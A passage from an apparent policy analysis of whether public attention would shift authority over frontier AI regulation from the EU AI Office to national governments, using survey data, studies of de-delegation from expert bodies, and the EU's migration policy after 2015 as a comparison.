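Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested this premise for AI in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a study released in July. The polling company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults online in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. In this conjoint experiment, respondents chose between proposals for regulating AI whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature mattered. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

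Across all seven countries, respondents were 2.9 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it was international instead of national (margin of error under one point), and 12.5 points more likely if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. The table shows both effects for each country.

| Country | International rather than national (points) | Safety rather than innovation (points) |
|---|---|---|
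| South Africa | +7.0 | +14.2 |
| India | +5.4 | +3.0 |
| Brazil | +4.6 | +9.3 |
| Germany | +4.2 | +21.0 |
| United Kingdom | +3.4 | +22.2 |
| United States | +0.4 | +16.8 |
| China | −4.0 | +1.3 |

The American figure in the first column is too small to distinguish from zero, and the safety figures for India and China fall just short of statistical significance.

Taken at face value, the premise that people prefer national control is false in five of the seven countries, including Germany, the only EU member among them. It holds in China, and Americans are indifferent. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers are less willing to share control because their countries have a competitive advantage, a pattern also found in research on trade and environmental policy. If so, the preference for national control is strongest in countries that have no pooled authority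 to take back.

Respondents preferred international rules more strongly for warfare (5.0 points) than for the workplace (2.2) or policing (1.6). This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that people will want national control over core state powers. Respondents may have been thinking of something like an arms control treaty, which limits other countries' weapons as well as their own. Chinese respondents again differed, strongly preferring national rules on military AI.

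In Germany and Britain, the aim of a proposal mattered at least five times as much to respondents as whether it was national or international. The German estimates imply that respondents would choose a national government proposal prioritizing safety about 61 percent of the time, and an international one prioritizing innovation about 44 percent of the time. Most would accept either level if it gave them the policy they wanted, so the study offers little support to people committed to EU-level governance either.

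Defenders of the premise can reasonably reply that the survey offered a mild version of international governance. It described the international option as rules that many countries agree on, and the national option as rules that each country sets for itself. It didn't mention foreign officials who could overrule a respondent's own government. Even so, people who disliked giving up sovereignty to solve global problems showed essentially no preference for the international option. The survey also used balanced introductions, and no party was telling respondents whom to blame. Postfunctionalists expect identity to matter after parties have mobilised it, so a survey conducted without that mobilisation can't refute them.

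The argument does not strictly need a majority of voters to want national control. Hooghe and Marks find the strongest opposition to integration among voters with an exclusive attachment to their nation, and such a minority can frighten a governing party that needs some of its votes. The study is fairly good evidence that Germany and Britain had no large demand for national control for a politician to take up at the end of 2025, but weak evidence about opinion after a hard campaign.

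### 4. Politicians gain by taking power back

National leaders like to keep control. In 2014 Christopher Bickerton, Dermot Hodson and Uwe Puetter used the term "new intergovernmentalism" for a pattern they saw after the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Governments cooperated in more and more fields but were reluctant to hand the new tasks to the Commission. They preferred to decide among themselves, above all in the European Council, where heads of government meet. Or they set up special-purpose bodies outside the Commission, such as the EU's diplomatic service and its emergency fund for euro countries. Hodson describes the result as integration with a high degree of government control and no treaty changes. By the time Genschel and Jachtenfuchs wrote, most EU staff worked outside the Commission.

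The control that leaders guard so carefully over European decisions gives them less reason to take powers back. A prime minister who has a say in a European decision can take credit for it at home and share the blame if it goes wrong, but has nobody to share the blame with for a purely national decision. Hodson and Puetter (2019) argue that integration intensified after Maastricht, although postfunctionalists expected it to stall, because mainstream governing parties found ways around public opposition. By this reasoning, leaders who wanted more control over frontier AI would try to strengthen the European AI Board, where each state has a representative, or move the AI Office's work to a separate agency, and would have little interest in repealing the AI Act.

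Governments can also try to keep voters out of an issue. Frank Schimmelfennig, in *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, argues that governments in a crisis choose whether to politicise or depoliticise an issue, depending mainly on the strength of cross-border pressure and whether they can manage it alone. A government that can cope alone may take up the voters' cause, while one that can't has a strong reason to call the subject technical and pass it to experts, as Hooghe and Marks say governments did in the euro crisis. The editors of a journal issue on this subject, summarised by JEPP Online, describe an "enabling dissensus", in which actors use public pressure to expand their own powers. Nicoli, in *The European Commission and EMU reform*, similarly suggests that politicisation can strengthen supranational institutions.

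Shielding decisions from voters may only postpone a backlash. Zürn sees today's politicisation as a reaction to decades in which governments moved important decisions to central banks, courts and international organisations. He cites a count in which autonomous regulators played a role in 73 percent of the policy areas studied. On this view, each time governments keep a decision out of public debate, they add to the resentment that the next populist party can use.

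Some politicians have also clearly benefited from asserting national control, though they did so selectively. Culpepper describes how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks and campaigned to bring finance back under national control, while working closely with German carmakers. BMW and Bayerische Landesbank are both large German companies, but Hungary's growth depended on the carmakers and the public resented the banks. Frontier AI developers somewhat resemble both. They are mostly foreign and not well liked, which makes them tempting targets, but a government that drove them away would cut its own firms off from the best models.

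### 5. Taking power back is feasible

A member state acting alone has no legal power to repeal the AI Act or supervise general-purpose models. It can refuse to cooperate, press for a safeguard clause, or use powers it still has in related fields, such as supervising banks that use AI.

Whether a national government can take back control in practice depends on the capacity it has kept. The EU has few resources of its own for core state powers. The Commission had just under 25,000 officials in 2014, while the American Department of Commerce alone had 44,000. Member states kept their soldiers, police officers and tax inspectors, and the EU regulated how they used them. A government that wants to control its own border again therefore already has guards, but few European governments have anyone who could examine a frontier model. This could change, since Britain's institute was testing frontier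 models within two years of opening.

A harder obstacle is that one state cannot contain a risk that crosses borders. A company can train a model in one country and serve users in all the others, and nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it or the developer has released it openly. A national ban would stop lawful use at home but not an attack launched from abroad with the same model. Neofunctionalists would expect this pressure to hold common institutions together, especially once governments and companies have invested in them.

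The need for cooperation does not guarantee cooperation. Jachtenfuchs and Genschel (2018), in *From market integration to core state powers*, argue that interdependence creates much the same demand for integrating core state powers as for integrating markets, but that the supply is more limited because conflicts are more often zero-sum, common action needs costly central capacities, and voters are watching. Hooghe and Marks make the related point that a functionally rational policy can still be politically impossible. Britain left the EU although most of its large manufacturers and financial firms wanted to stay.

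The cross-border argument supports a worldwide agreement more than it supports the AI Office over national regulators, because even the EU as a whole cannot contain a model that a developer trains in California or Hangzhou. The EU does have more bargaining power than a single member state. A developer that dislikes a national regulator's order can threaten to withdraw from that country, but withdrawing from all 27 would cost it much more.

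### One accident, two framings

Suppose an American company's model runs AI agents at banks in several member states. The AI Office has seen the developer's safety documents and has not intervened. One weekend the agents corrupt payment records, and millions of people cannot use their cards for four days. In this example, only the story that politicians and newspapers tell about these facts varies.

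In one version of the story, people are angry that nobody stopped the accident. They ask why the AI Office had so few engineers and why it let the model stay on the market. Attention is very high, but the argument for renationalisation fails here because it assumes that people care who decides, when they would accept anyone able to stop the next accident. The quickest remedy is to use existing powers, so we would expect the AI Office to get more money and stricter instructions, and the commissioners and the European Parliament to watch it much more closely. Brussels would keep its power or gain more, and the specialists would lose some of their freedom.

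In the other version, the story is "foreigners decide for us". If people mean executives in California, they would naturally demand a European authority strong enough to face them, and the result would be much like that of the first story. If they mean officials in Brussels, they want their own government to decide instead. A party that already campaigns against the EU can easily add this example to its speeches, and mainstream parties start to worry about losing voters to it. Ministers then look for something they can do at once. They might order domestic banks to stop using the model, on the ground that they are responsible for bank supervision, and demand a safeguard clause that would let them suspend a model themselves next time. The law on frontier models would not have changed, but national governments would have gained some authority in practice.

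The first story can also turn into the second. A finance minister, asked on television why the government did nothing, can truthfully answer that the law gave it no authority over the model. This answer protects the minister but does little to defend the AI Office. It is easy to give, and a minister of any party might give it without intending to weaken the EU.

Lundgren and Tallberg's results suggest that Germans would initially be more inclined to accept the explanation "nobody stopped it" than to blame Brussels, because safety affected German respondents' choices much more than the level of regulation did. Blaming Brussels would be far easier if the AI Office had overruled a warning from a national authority, or if the accident had harmed only one country.

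### Which premises carry the argument

Public attention supports the argument less than its place at the top suggests. Zürn and Rauh start from the same attention and see how power could stay with international bodies or grow there, so public attention alone cannot show which way power will move. The politicians' gain also gives little support on its own, since it depends on what voters want and on whether a government can manage without partners.

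The argument that attention moves power to national governments depends on two claims about voters, that they care who makes decisions about AI and that they prefer their own government to make them. Neither claim had much support in Europe at the end of 2025. Both could gain support quickly, though, because a political party can turn the question of who decides into a grievance, and an accident can give it an opportunity to do so.

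Whether the grievance then moves any power depends on feasibility. Schimmelfennig argues that politicisation cannot explain why the euro crisis and the crisis over Europe's internal borders had different outcomes, because both were similarly politicised. In his account, the commitments and dependence created by earlier integration overrode domestic opposition in the euro crisis but not in the border crisis. If he is right, feasibility deserves more weight than attention. Frontier AI looks closer to the euro case as long as most European states cannot assess a model themselves, but the comparison weakens with each state that builds a capable testing institute.

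Governments may also want control of frontier models for security reasons, whether or not voters ask for it. The British government drafted its clause on inspecting foreign AI firms under very little public pressure. National power over AI could therefore grow even if the argument from public attention is wrong.

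## What studies of many agencies and international bodies found

If public attention regularly moved power back to elected politicians, bodies that politicians attack should lose powers fairly often. Researchers have looked for such losses among courts, central banks, regulators and international organisations, and found that most kept their powers. But the studies mostly start from politicians' attacks or from the delegation of powers, and do not measure public attention, so they provide little evidence of how often attention leads to an attack.

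### Why most bodies under attack kept their powers

In 2022 Thatcher and colleagues edited a special issue of the journal *Governance* on attempts to reverse delegation. It covers the World Trade Organization, regional human rights courts, the European Central Bank, the Basel Committee (which sets international standards for banks), central banks in Latin America and national regulators in Europe. The editors count a change as de-delegation only if politicians alter a body's formal mandate, by abolishing it, removing powers or adding legal controls. They describe a body's room for manoeuvre as a difference:

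zone of discretion = powers delegated − controls available to politicians

A body can therefore keep every power and still lose discretion, for example if ministers gain control of its budget.

Politicians attacked the WTO and the human rights courts hardest, but these were the most difficult to change because all member states usually have to agree to change their mandates. Governments more often weakened national regulators and central banks, which takes only an ordinary law, but most of these changes were small or short-lived. When Latin American governments weakened central banks, they mainly did it by requiring them to finance budget deficits, while many governments in the region made their central banks more independent.

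Thatcher and colleagues give several reasons why formal powers survived. Some politicians backed down when they saw what they would lose, such as investors' trust or someone to blame for unpopular decisions. The bodies also had allies. The Basel Committee rallied its supporters, and the European Commission defended both the committee and national regulators. Politicians also had easier ways to get what they wanted, such as appointing loyalists or ignoring decisions. Zimbabwe's government under Robert Mugabe refused to appoint new judges to the court of southern Africa's regional community, which paralysed the court and led to its suspension.

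These easier methods make the main finding less reassuring for expert bodies. If a government can disable a court by leaving seats empty, the court's unchanged mandate is weak evidence of its independence.

The editors picked important bodies that had faced severe criticism, where they expected de-delegation to be more likely than elsewhere. That makes it more impressive that most formal powers survived, but a sample of famous disputes cannot show how often de-delegation happens in general. Many of these bodies also had treaties, long records and professional communities to protect them. The AI Office has little such protection, so it may be easier to weaken.

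### How EU law protected national regulators

The most detailed evidence comes from Rangoni and Thatcher (2022), in *National De-delegation in Multi-Level Settings*. They searched legislation, newspapers and earlier research for every known case of de-delegation affecting telecoms and electricity regulators in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain between 2000 and 2020. They also interviewed senior officials. No government abolished a regulator outright, although some merged several into one.

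The totals below are counts of the entries in their tables, which list the changes for each regulator. New controls, such as a budget that depends on ministers, count as losses, and removed controls count as gains.

| Country | Losses | Losses later reversed or expired | Losses with no recorded reversal | New gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 2 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| France | 3 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Germany | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
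| Italy | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Spain | 14 | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| **Total** | **27** | **11** | **16** | **76** |

Rangoni and Thatcher conclude that de-delegation was limited because governments abandoned most attempts, made them temporary or later reversed them. The count supports this less firmly than their wording suggests, since only 14 of 30 attempts (27 losses of powers and three abandoned proposals) failed or did not last. The other 16 lasted at least until the study ended. Their other argument is stronger, since regulators gained nearly three times as many powers as they lost. However, both counts give every power equal weight, so the right to allocate telephone numbers counts as much as the right to set a dominant company's prices.

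Spain accounts for more than half the losses, and the treatment of its telecoms regulator shows how governments imposed them. Immediately after the regulator heavily fined Telefónica, the former monopoly, the government capped the fines the regulator could impose. In the early 2010s the government took over the power to impose obligations on telecoms companies, which the regulator called a "theft of competences". When the government later merged several regulators into one, it cut short the terms of the telecoms regulator's head and a board member.

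The regulator's protests achieved little until the Commission threatened an infringement procedure, which can bring a member state before the EU's Court of Justice for breaking EU law. The government then gave back the power over obligations. The German government had exempted Deutsche Telekom, which was more than 40 percent state-owned, from opening its new broadband networks to competitors, but changed the law after the Commission took it to court and won. The French government dropped a plan to place its own commissioner inside the telecoms regulator after the Commission threatened legal action, though the regulator and opposition politicians had also resisted.

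Rangoni and Thatcher considered other explanations for why the losses were limited. Governments do not appear to have been copying one another, because they gave up or reversed their attempts at scattered dates. European networks of regulators publicly criticised governments that weakened their members, and this helped a little. One interviewee said that governments worried more about the Commission's infringement procedures than about letters from the telecoms network. EU law also added powers directly, accounting for about half of the new gains in the four continental countries. It accounts for only one of Britain's 23, which shows that regulators can gain powers without pressure from Brussels.

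None of these powers was transferred across a national border, but the study shows that supranational institutions can prevent de-delegation within a state. The Commission could similarly protect market surveillance authorities for AI from their own ministers where the AI Act sets requirements for those authorities. No comparable institution protects the AI Office, because it is part of the Commission.

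Public anger was also only one of the motives. Rising household electricity bills led some governments to take back control of prices. But telecoms regulators lost powers even though telecoms prices were falling, because governments mostly wanted to protect large national companies. Some of the 27 losses would therefore probably have happened even if voters had never noticed the regulators.

### Gaining control without taking powers back

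Governments can also respond to delegation by organising themselves better. In *Denationalization and the recentring of political authority in multilevel governance*, Trein and Maggetti (2024) studied "recentring", meaning reforms that strengthen the centre of government by joining up separate policies or making public bodies coordinate. For example, a government might combine unemployment benefits with job-search services, or set up a unit to coordinate several ministries. Recentring gives the central government more control over powers it already has, without taking any from agencies or the EU.

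The dataset covers environment, health, migration and unemployment policy in 13 rich democracies from 1980 to 2014. Each observation is one policy field in one country in one year, and 549 of the 1,820 observations contain a recentring reform. The models estimate how the probability of a reform varies with different kinds of delegation, controlling for factors such as the parties in government, public debt and trends over time.

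Countries that had delegated more to independent regulators passed more of these reforms. The estimated probability of a reform in a given year roughly doubles between the lowest and highest numbers of regulators in the data, and rises from 21 to 45 percent between the least and most independent regulators. Having an EU agency in the same policy field is associated with an increase of about 7 percentage points. Delegation to specialised international organisations, such as the World Health Organization, made no clear difference, and stronger regional governments were associated with fewer reforms.

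These figures do not show that delegation caused the reforms. Trein and Maggetti describe their work as exploratory, and a government that likes reorganising the state may both create agencies and coordinate them. The link is also indirect because the count of regulators covers fifteen sectors in each country, including electricity and telecoms, so the analysis might link a new telecoms regulator to a reform of health policy. Trein and Maggetti had no direct measure of regulators' independence over time, so they estimated it from the type of legal system, the age of the agency and how political senior civil service posts were. They recorded what reforms were meant to do but did not check whether governments carried them out.

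Recentring was less likely when a policy field's main problem was worse, as measured by unemployment, child mortality, greenhouse gas emissions or the number of migrants. This goes against the idea that governments pull power to the centre most when problems are greatest. However, these figures measure conditions rather than public attention, and a sudden shock might have a different effect.

Trein and Maggetti interpret their findings as a sign that governments regain control by coordinating agencies rather than by cutting their powers. If they are right, a count of powers returned from Brussels would miss much of what national governments do. For example, a prime minister could set up a strong unit to direct every ministry's AI policy while the AI Office kept all its powers.

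### When delegation itself causes the dispute

Onoda (2023), in *Rationing drugs in England and France*, argues that delegating decisions to an expert body can cause political attacks on it, whereas the studies so far treat such attacks as external events. An agency with the final say can make decisions that hurt identifiable people, which politicians would avoid. Those people then campaign against the decisions, and if the press takes up their case, the dispute grows.

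England gave the final say to an agency, the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which it created in 1999. When NICE judged a drug poor value for money, the National Health Service generally did not have to pay for it. Drug companies and patient groups campaigned against its refusals, especially of cancer drugs, and won wide media coverage. Before the 2010 election the Conservative leader, David Cameron, promised a separate fund for cancer drugs that NICE had rejected. The fund had spent £968 million by March 2015.

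In France, an expert agency gave its opinion on drugs, but the health minister decided which ones to pay for. Ministers of both main parties kept paying for drugs that the experts thought had too little benefit, so there were fewer refusals to dispute. One of these drugs was Mediator, a diabetes treatment alleged to have caused between 500 and 2,000 deaths before its withdrawal in 2009.

The cancer fund also shows why formal powers are an incomplete measure. NICE could still reject a drug, but that no longer kept the drug out of the health service. A study that recorded only changes to NICE's mandate could miss the override.

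Onoda warns against generalising, and a comparison of two countries cannot rule out all the other differences between them as explanations. He also expects the mechanism to work only when an agency acts independently and its decisions cause visible losses. Most frontier AI bodies cannot yet impose such losses. The Commission could do so by restricting a popular model, but the commissioners would make that decision, not specialists. By Onoda's reasoning, that arrangement makes a backlash less likely but also makes unpopular safety decisions less likely.

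### Transfers to and from international organisations

The studies of national agencies do not settle whether authority returns from international bodies to national governments. In *The politics of IO authority transfers*, Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2024) argue that since international organisations became politicised, governments have almost stopped transferring authority to or from them by treaty. In their account, authority still moves in two other ways. In informal internationalisation, an organisation gains authority without a new treaty. In unilateral renationalisation, one state takes authority back by itself. The University of Jena's summary of the article gives the European Central Bank's growing power as an example of the first and Brexit as an example of the second.

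Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl explain both with their Political Contest Theory. It builds on the postfunctionalist idea that public disputes over international authority divide people who want decisions made within the national community from people with a more cosmopolitan outlook. The nationally minded side finds it easier to mobilise the public, which helps it push through unilateral exits. The cosmopolitan side holds more power inside institutions, which it can use to expand their authority informally. Each success strengthens the opposing side's case, so they expect the dispute to become more polarised.

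Under this theory, both predictions about public attention can be true. Power could return to one state and grow in EU institutions during the same period, as it did with Brexit and the European Central Bank. But these are extreme cases, and an explanation that fits both does not show how common either outcome is.

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses a dataset of 488 exits since 1914, or between four and five a year. Nearly two hundred states belong to dozens of organisations each, so the chance that a given state leaves a given organisation in a given year must be well below 1 percent. Many exits are also temporary, and states often use them to press for changes. But the exit rate covers all memberships, including many that hardly any voters have heard of, and it leaves out partial returns of authority, such as an opt-out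 or a refusal to comply.

*Are authoritative international organizations challenged more* analysed repeated criticisms and withdrawals by member states and found no consistent sign that organisations with more authority faced more of them. This fits poorly with Zürn's argument that resistance grows with an organisation's authority, although he was also writing about parties and campaigners, and the study looked only at member states.

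### Whether the studies give a base rate

No study estimates the probability that an expert body will lose powers once it attracts public attention. To do so, researchers would need a sample of bodies chosen without regard to what later happened to them, a measure of public attention from before any loss of powers, and a record of what each body lost. The *Governance* special issue covers bodies that were already under attack. Rangoni and Thatcher come closest to a full list, but they selected two politically important industries and did not measure attention over time.

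An estimate from their data would depend heavily on the definition of a loss. If we count each country's telecoms and electricity regulators separately, nine of the ten suffered at least one loss, six had a loss with no recorded reversal, and none disappeared without a successor. The rate would therefore be 90 percent if it included anything politicians took back, but zero if it included only cases where they ended delegation. All ten regulators also gained powers.

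The starting estimate of the probability that all the Commission's powers over frontier AI will be formally returned should therefore be low, though the studies can't provide a number. The estimate for smaller losses of power and tighter political control should be considerably higher. Both estimates are about elected politicians gaining power at any level, and there is even less evidence that they gain it for national governments in particular.

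## Migration policy after the 2015 refugee crisis

Public attention should be more likely to return power to national governments in migration policy than in other areas, because the subject occupied European voters for years and border control is a core state power. National governments regained some control after 2015, mostly by using exceptions in EU rules or ignoring a joint EU decision. But over the same period, the EU's border and asylum agencies grew many times over.

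### Open borders and the Dublin rule

Most EU countries and a few neighbours, such as Norway and Switzerland, belong to the Schengen area and do not routinely check passports at the borders between them, so someone who lands in Italy can usually take a train to Germany without being checked. Each country still runs its own asylum system, so the EU needs a rule about which one must examine a claim. The Dublin Regulation gave priority to family ties and visas, but for most people who arrived without permission, responsibility fell to the country they had entered first.

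This put most of the responsibility on countries at the edge of the area, above all Greece and Italy. Their authorities had little reason to register people who wanted to travel north, because registering them would make the country responsible for their asylum claims. Northern governments depended on border guards and asylum offices that they did not control. The system broke down in 2015, just after the EU had finished a long reform of its asylum laws. An essay from IEMed, a research institute in Barcelona, attributes the breakdown to the decision to keep the Dublin rule.

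### The relocation scheme

A little over a million people reached Europe by sea in 2015, compared with about 216,000 the year before. Most crossed from Turkey to the Greek islands. In Eurobarometer surveys, the share of respondents naming immigration as one of the EU's two most important issues rose from 24 percent in autumn 2014 to 38 percent the following spring and 58 percent in autumn 2015. Asked about their own country, 36 percent named immigration, the same share as named unemployment. Irregular migration was still the top concern in spring 2019, according to Petroni's *EU Integration and Policy (In)coherence towards Irregular Migration*.

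In September 2015, EU governments agreed to move 160,000 asylum seekers out of the most affected countries within two years. They passed the larger of two decisions, covering 120,000 people, by qualified majority. Czechia, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against it, and Finland abstained. This was a very strong form of supranational authority, because governments that lost the vote still had to take in asylum seekers.

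Several member states refused to accept the EU quotas for relocating asylum seekers. Poland had voted in favour, but a new government led by the Law and Justice party took office two months later and would not take part. Hungary's government held a referendum in 2016 in which 98 percent of valid votes were against the quotas, although turnout was too low for the result to count. Poland and Hungary took nobody under the scheme, and Czechia took 12 people.

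The EU's Court of Justice twice ruled against governments that opposed the relocation scheme. In September 2017 it dismissed a challenge by Hungary and Slovakia. In April 2020 it ruled that Poland, Hungary and Czechia had broken EU law, and rejected their argument that their responsibility for public order and security allowed them to disregard the scheme altogether. But the scheme had expired two and a half years earlier, so the ruling did not force the three governments to take anyone in.

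Member states relocated about 34,700 people, or 22 percent of the original 160,000. The three governments' open defiance mattered more as a precedent than for its effect on this total, because their combined quotas came to only about 10,000. Another 54,000 places were meant for people in Hungary, but Hungary declined to be treated as a country in need of help, and the EU later let states use those places to resettle Syrians from Turkey. That left a legal target of about 98,000. The scheme also covered only nationalities whose asylum claims succeeded at least three-quarters of the time, and many people had already travelled north on their own.

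The refusing states also blocked a new transfer of authority, which is not quite the same as taking power back. Governments had never before let the EU allocate asylum seekers to them against their will.

### Border checks that governments kept renewing

Border checks are a clearer case of renationalisation, because countries in the Schengen area had given them up. Germany brought them back at the Austrian border on 13 September 2015, and Austria, Slovenia, Hungary, Sweden, Norway and Denmark followed within four months. A safeguard clause in the common Schengen rules allows this when a government faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security.

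Until then, governments had used the clause sparingly. The European Commission's numbered list of notices, *Member States' notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026), has 36 entries from October 2006 to June 2015, most of them for summits and football tournaments. Germany's notice of September 2015 is number 37, and by August 2026 the list had reached 500. The increase looks larger than it was because each renewal gets its own number and the total includes checks during the Covid pandemic, but several governments have renewed their checks for years.

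Governments have changed their reasons for border checks over time. Austria first cited the large number of people seeking protection, added the coronavirus in 2020, and by 2026 was citing the Balkan migration routes, pressure on its asylum system, Russia's war against Ukraine and the conflict with Iran. These changes mattered legally because the Court of Justice ruled in 2022, in a case about Austria's checks, that a government could not exceed the six-month limit then in force unless it faced a new threat. In 2024, EU legislators rewrote the rules, which brought the law closer to what governments were already doing. According to the European Commission, a government can now renew foreseeable checks for up to two years, and for a third year in a major exceptional situation.

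The Commission monitors these checks and must give an opinion when they last more than a year, but it cannot simply order a government to end them. In June 2026 it assessed nine countries and recommended that all of them work towards lifting their checks. In *Commission issues opinions on temporary internal border controls in Schengen Area* (2026), it accepted that governments had genuine concerns but said that police spot checks and vehicle-tracking technology would work better. Maynard (2026), in *Is the Commission Finally Tightening the Leash on Schengen Border Controls?*, notes that the opinions acknowledged breaches but did not call the checks unlawful. Germany rejected the recommendation within two days (Euronews, *Germany rejects EU request to scrap internal border controls*, 2026).

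The number of arrivals only partly explains why the checks have lasted. When the Commission published its opinions, the commissioner for migration, Magnus Brunner, said that illegal crossings into the EU had fallen by another 40 percent in 2026. Then, in late July, more than 80,000 people crossed from Morocco into the Spanish city of Ceuta, according to Teraz.sk's *Nemecko informovalo EK o predĺžení hraničných kontrol* (2026). Italy began checking arrivals from Spain on 1 August, and Spain began checking arrivals from Italy a week later. In October, Denmark extended its checks until May 2027, citing Ceuta, terrorism and sabotage, according to onvista's *Dänemark verlängert Kontrollen an deutscher Grenze* (2026).

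Eight countries were still running checks in November 2026, and seven of them planned to continue into 2027, according to 24 Канал's *В цих 7 країнах Шенгенської зони досі проводять перевірки на кордоні* (2026). Slovenia and the Netherlands, both among the Commission's nine, were no longer on the list. The checks are also lighter than those at the old borders, since most governments stop only some travellers. In practice, governments have regained the right to decide who gets checked for long periods at a time, but they have not restored pre-Schengen border controls.

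### What the EU agencies gained

Frontex, the EU's border agency, began work in 2005 as a coordinator that borrowed guards and equipment from national governments. Its budget grew from about €143 million in 2015 to about €1.1 billion in 2025. The budget of the European Asylum Support Office, which helped countries process asylum claims, grew from about €16 million in 2015 to around €170 million in 2022, when it became the EU Agency for Asylum. Three laws enlarged the agencies' staff and mandates.

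| Law | Agency | Staff it can call on | New task or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Frontex | At least 1,500 national border guards, available at short notice | Assessing how well each state can guard its border |
| 2019 | Frontex | A standing corps of 10,000 by 2027, including 3,000 of its own staff | Deploying its own armed and uniformed officers |
| 2021 | EU Agency for Asylum | A reserve of 500 national experts | Monitoring how states apply asylum law |

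Majone observed that European governments gave the EU tasks more readily than the means to perform them. In migration, they provided plenty of means but kept command. Frontex officers at a border take instructions from the host country. Staff from the EU's asylum agency can interview applicants and prepare files, but national authorities decide the claims.

In December 2015 the Commission proposed that it could send Frontex to a failing border even if the country concerned objected. Governments chose to give that decision to the Council instead, and the host country still has to agree a plan with the agency. If the country refuses to cooperate, other Schengen countries may eventually be allowed to restore national checks at their borders with it, which is the EU's strongest means of enforcing common border management.

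Public attention also affected which parts of migration policy grew. Hadj Abdou, a political scientist, argues that politicisation pushed the EU towards stricter border control and returns, while common asylum policy remained stuck. Governments disagreed about who should take in refugees but could agree to pay for more guards. Neither agency lost powers to national ministers during the years of greatest public attention, contrary to the simple prediction that expert bodies will shrink when voters notice them. But the agencies may have grown because they did little that a minister would resent.

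### Failing forward

Jones, Kelemen and Meunier (2016) developed an explanation for this kind of growth in *Failing Forward?*, an article about the euro crisis. In their account, governments with different preferences have to agree, so they settle for an incomplete arrangement whose gaps later help to cause a crisis. They respond with another partial agreement, which closes some gaps and leaves others for the next crisis. Scipioni (2018) applied the idea to asylum and migration, treating crises as a recurring part of integration rather than as outside shocks.

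The first part of the account fits migration well. Governments removed the borders between them without creating a common border force or asylum system. *Openness versus helplessness* (geopolitique.eu, 2021) describes the resulting system as "robust on paper". When it broke down, governments paid for a larger Frontex and asylum agency, but the country of first entry remained responsible for most claims.

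The account explains border checks less well, because they are a step backwards that some governments have kept up for eleven years. It is also difficult to test, because almost any reform after a crisis can count as a step forward. Postfunctionalism helps to complete the explanation. Voters who cared about sovereignty made governments reluctant to share control over asylum, which kept the reforms small. The two theories are compatible if the crisis creates the demand for common action and public attention limits how much authority governments will give up.

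Lavenex, in *‘Failing Forward’ Towards Which Europe?*, objects that asking whether a crisis produced more or less European integration ignores what the EU does with its authority. She sees a growing mismatch between the EU's protective ideals and its restrictive practice, which she calls organised hypocrisy. Her objection applies to measuring integration by budgets, since a tenfold increase in an asylum agency's budget does not show whether refugees are any better protected.

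### The 2024 pact

The EU adopted its next partial step, the Pact on Migration and Asylum, in 2024 and began applying it on 12 June 2026. The pact introduced faster procedures at the external border and common screening of people who arrive irregularly. It replaced the Dublin Regulation but kept much of the first-entry rule. It also created an annual "solidarity pool" to help the countries under most pressure. Every other member state must contribute unless exempt, but it can choose between accepting asylum seekers, paying money, and providing staff and equipment.

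The main difference from 2015 is that a government can now refuse to take any asylum seekers and still comply with EU law by paying instead. The reference level for 2027 is 30,000 relocations or €600 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026). That works out to €20,000 for each asylum seeker a government doesn't accept.

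The table compares governments' aims in each scheme with the results. The 2026 figure comes from Euronews' *EU to relocate just 1,283 asylum seekers in 2026* (2026), and the pledges for 2027 come from Német's *Közel tízmillió euró értékű segítséget ajánlott fel Magyarország az EU migrációs alapjába* (2026).

| Period | Common target or reference level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 to September 2017 | 160,000, later about 98,000 | About 34,700 people relocated |
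| 2026 | 30,000 for a full year | 1,283 relocations |
| 2027 | 30,000 | 10,732 relocations pledged |

The 2026 figure is low partly because the pact applied for only about half the year. For 2027, Germany and France offered 9,753 of the 10,732 places, or 91 percent. Governments also offered almost €139 million in cash and other help worth €17.8 million. If each relocation counts as €20,000, the pledges total about €371 million, a little over 60 percent of the reference level. Some of the pledged relocations may not involve moving anyone, because the pact lets a country count people already on its territory whose claims another state should have handled.

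The rules allow much of the shortfall. Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia and Poland received full exemptions for 2027 because they had dealt with a lot of migration in recent years. Bulgaria will take ten people. The countries receiving help, Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Spain, do not have to fulfil their own pledges.

Hungary has partly softened its refusal to take part in the EU migration pact. In June 2026 the interior minister in its new government, led by the Tisza party, told parliament that Hungary had no plan for implementing the pact and would not submit one (Czinkóczi 2026, *A Tisza-kormány elutasította az EU migrációs paktumának végrehajtását*). In December it offered €9.96 million of other help instead of accepting asylum seekers. Slovakia made a similar offer worth €5.9 million. Neither country had contributed to the 2026 pool. Poland, Hungary and Czechia, the three countries that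 lost in court in 2020, will relocate nobody in 2027 either, Poland and Czechia because they have exemptions and Hungary because it chose another form of help.

A court can make defiance expensive while the obligation is still in force. In 2024 the Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million a day until it complied with an earlier ruling on its treatment of asylum seekers. By December 2026 Hungary was hoping for a deal to end the daily fine, according to Euronews' *Hungary hopeful of deal to lift EU's €1 million-a-day migration fines* (2026). The change of government may have mattered as much as the money, but Viktor Orbán's government had ignored the relocation ruling, which carried no fine.

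### How far migration resembles frontier AI

Governments did not repeal Schengen or close an EU agency despite more than a decade of intense attention. They regained national control mainly through the safeguard clause and refusals, and later through choices and exemptions written into the law. If voters turned against EU supervision of AI, we would expect governments to try similar methods before repeal.

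Some of those methods would work less well on frontier models. Relocation needed national officials to accept people, so a government could block it by doing nothing. But the Commission supervises developers of general-purpose models directly, without needing a member state to act first. Refusing to act would be more effective in the parts of the AI Act that national market surveillance authorities enforce. National control would also return more slowly than it did at the borders, where governments already had the staff.

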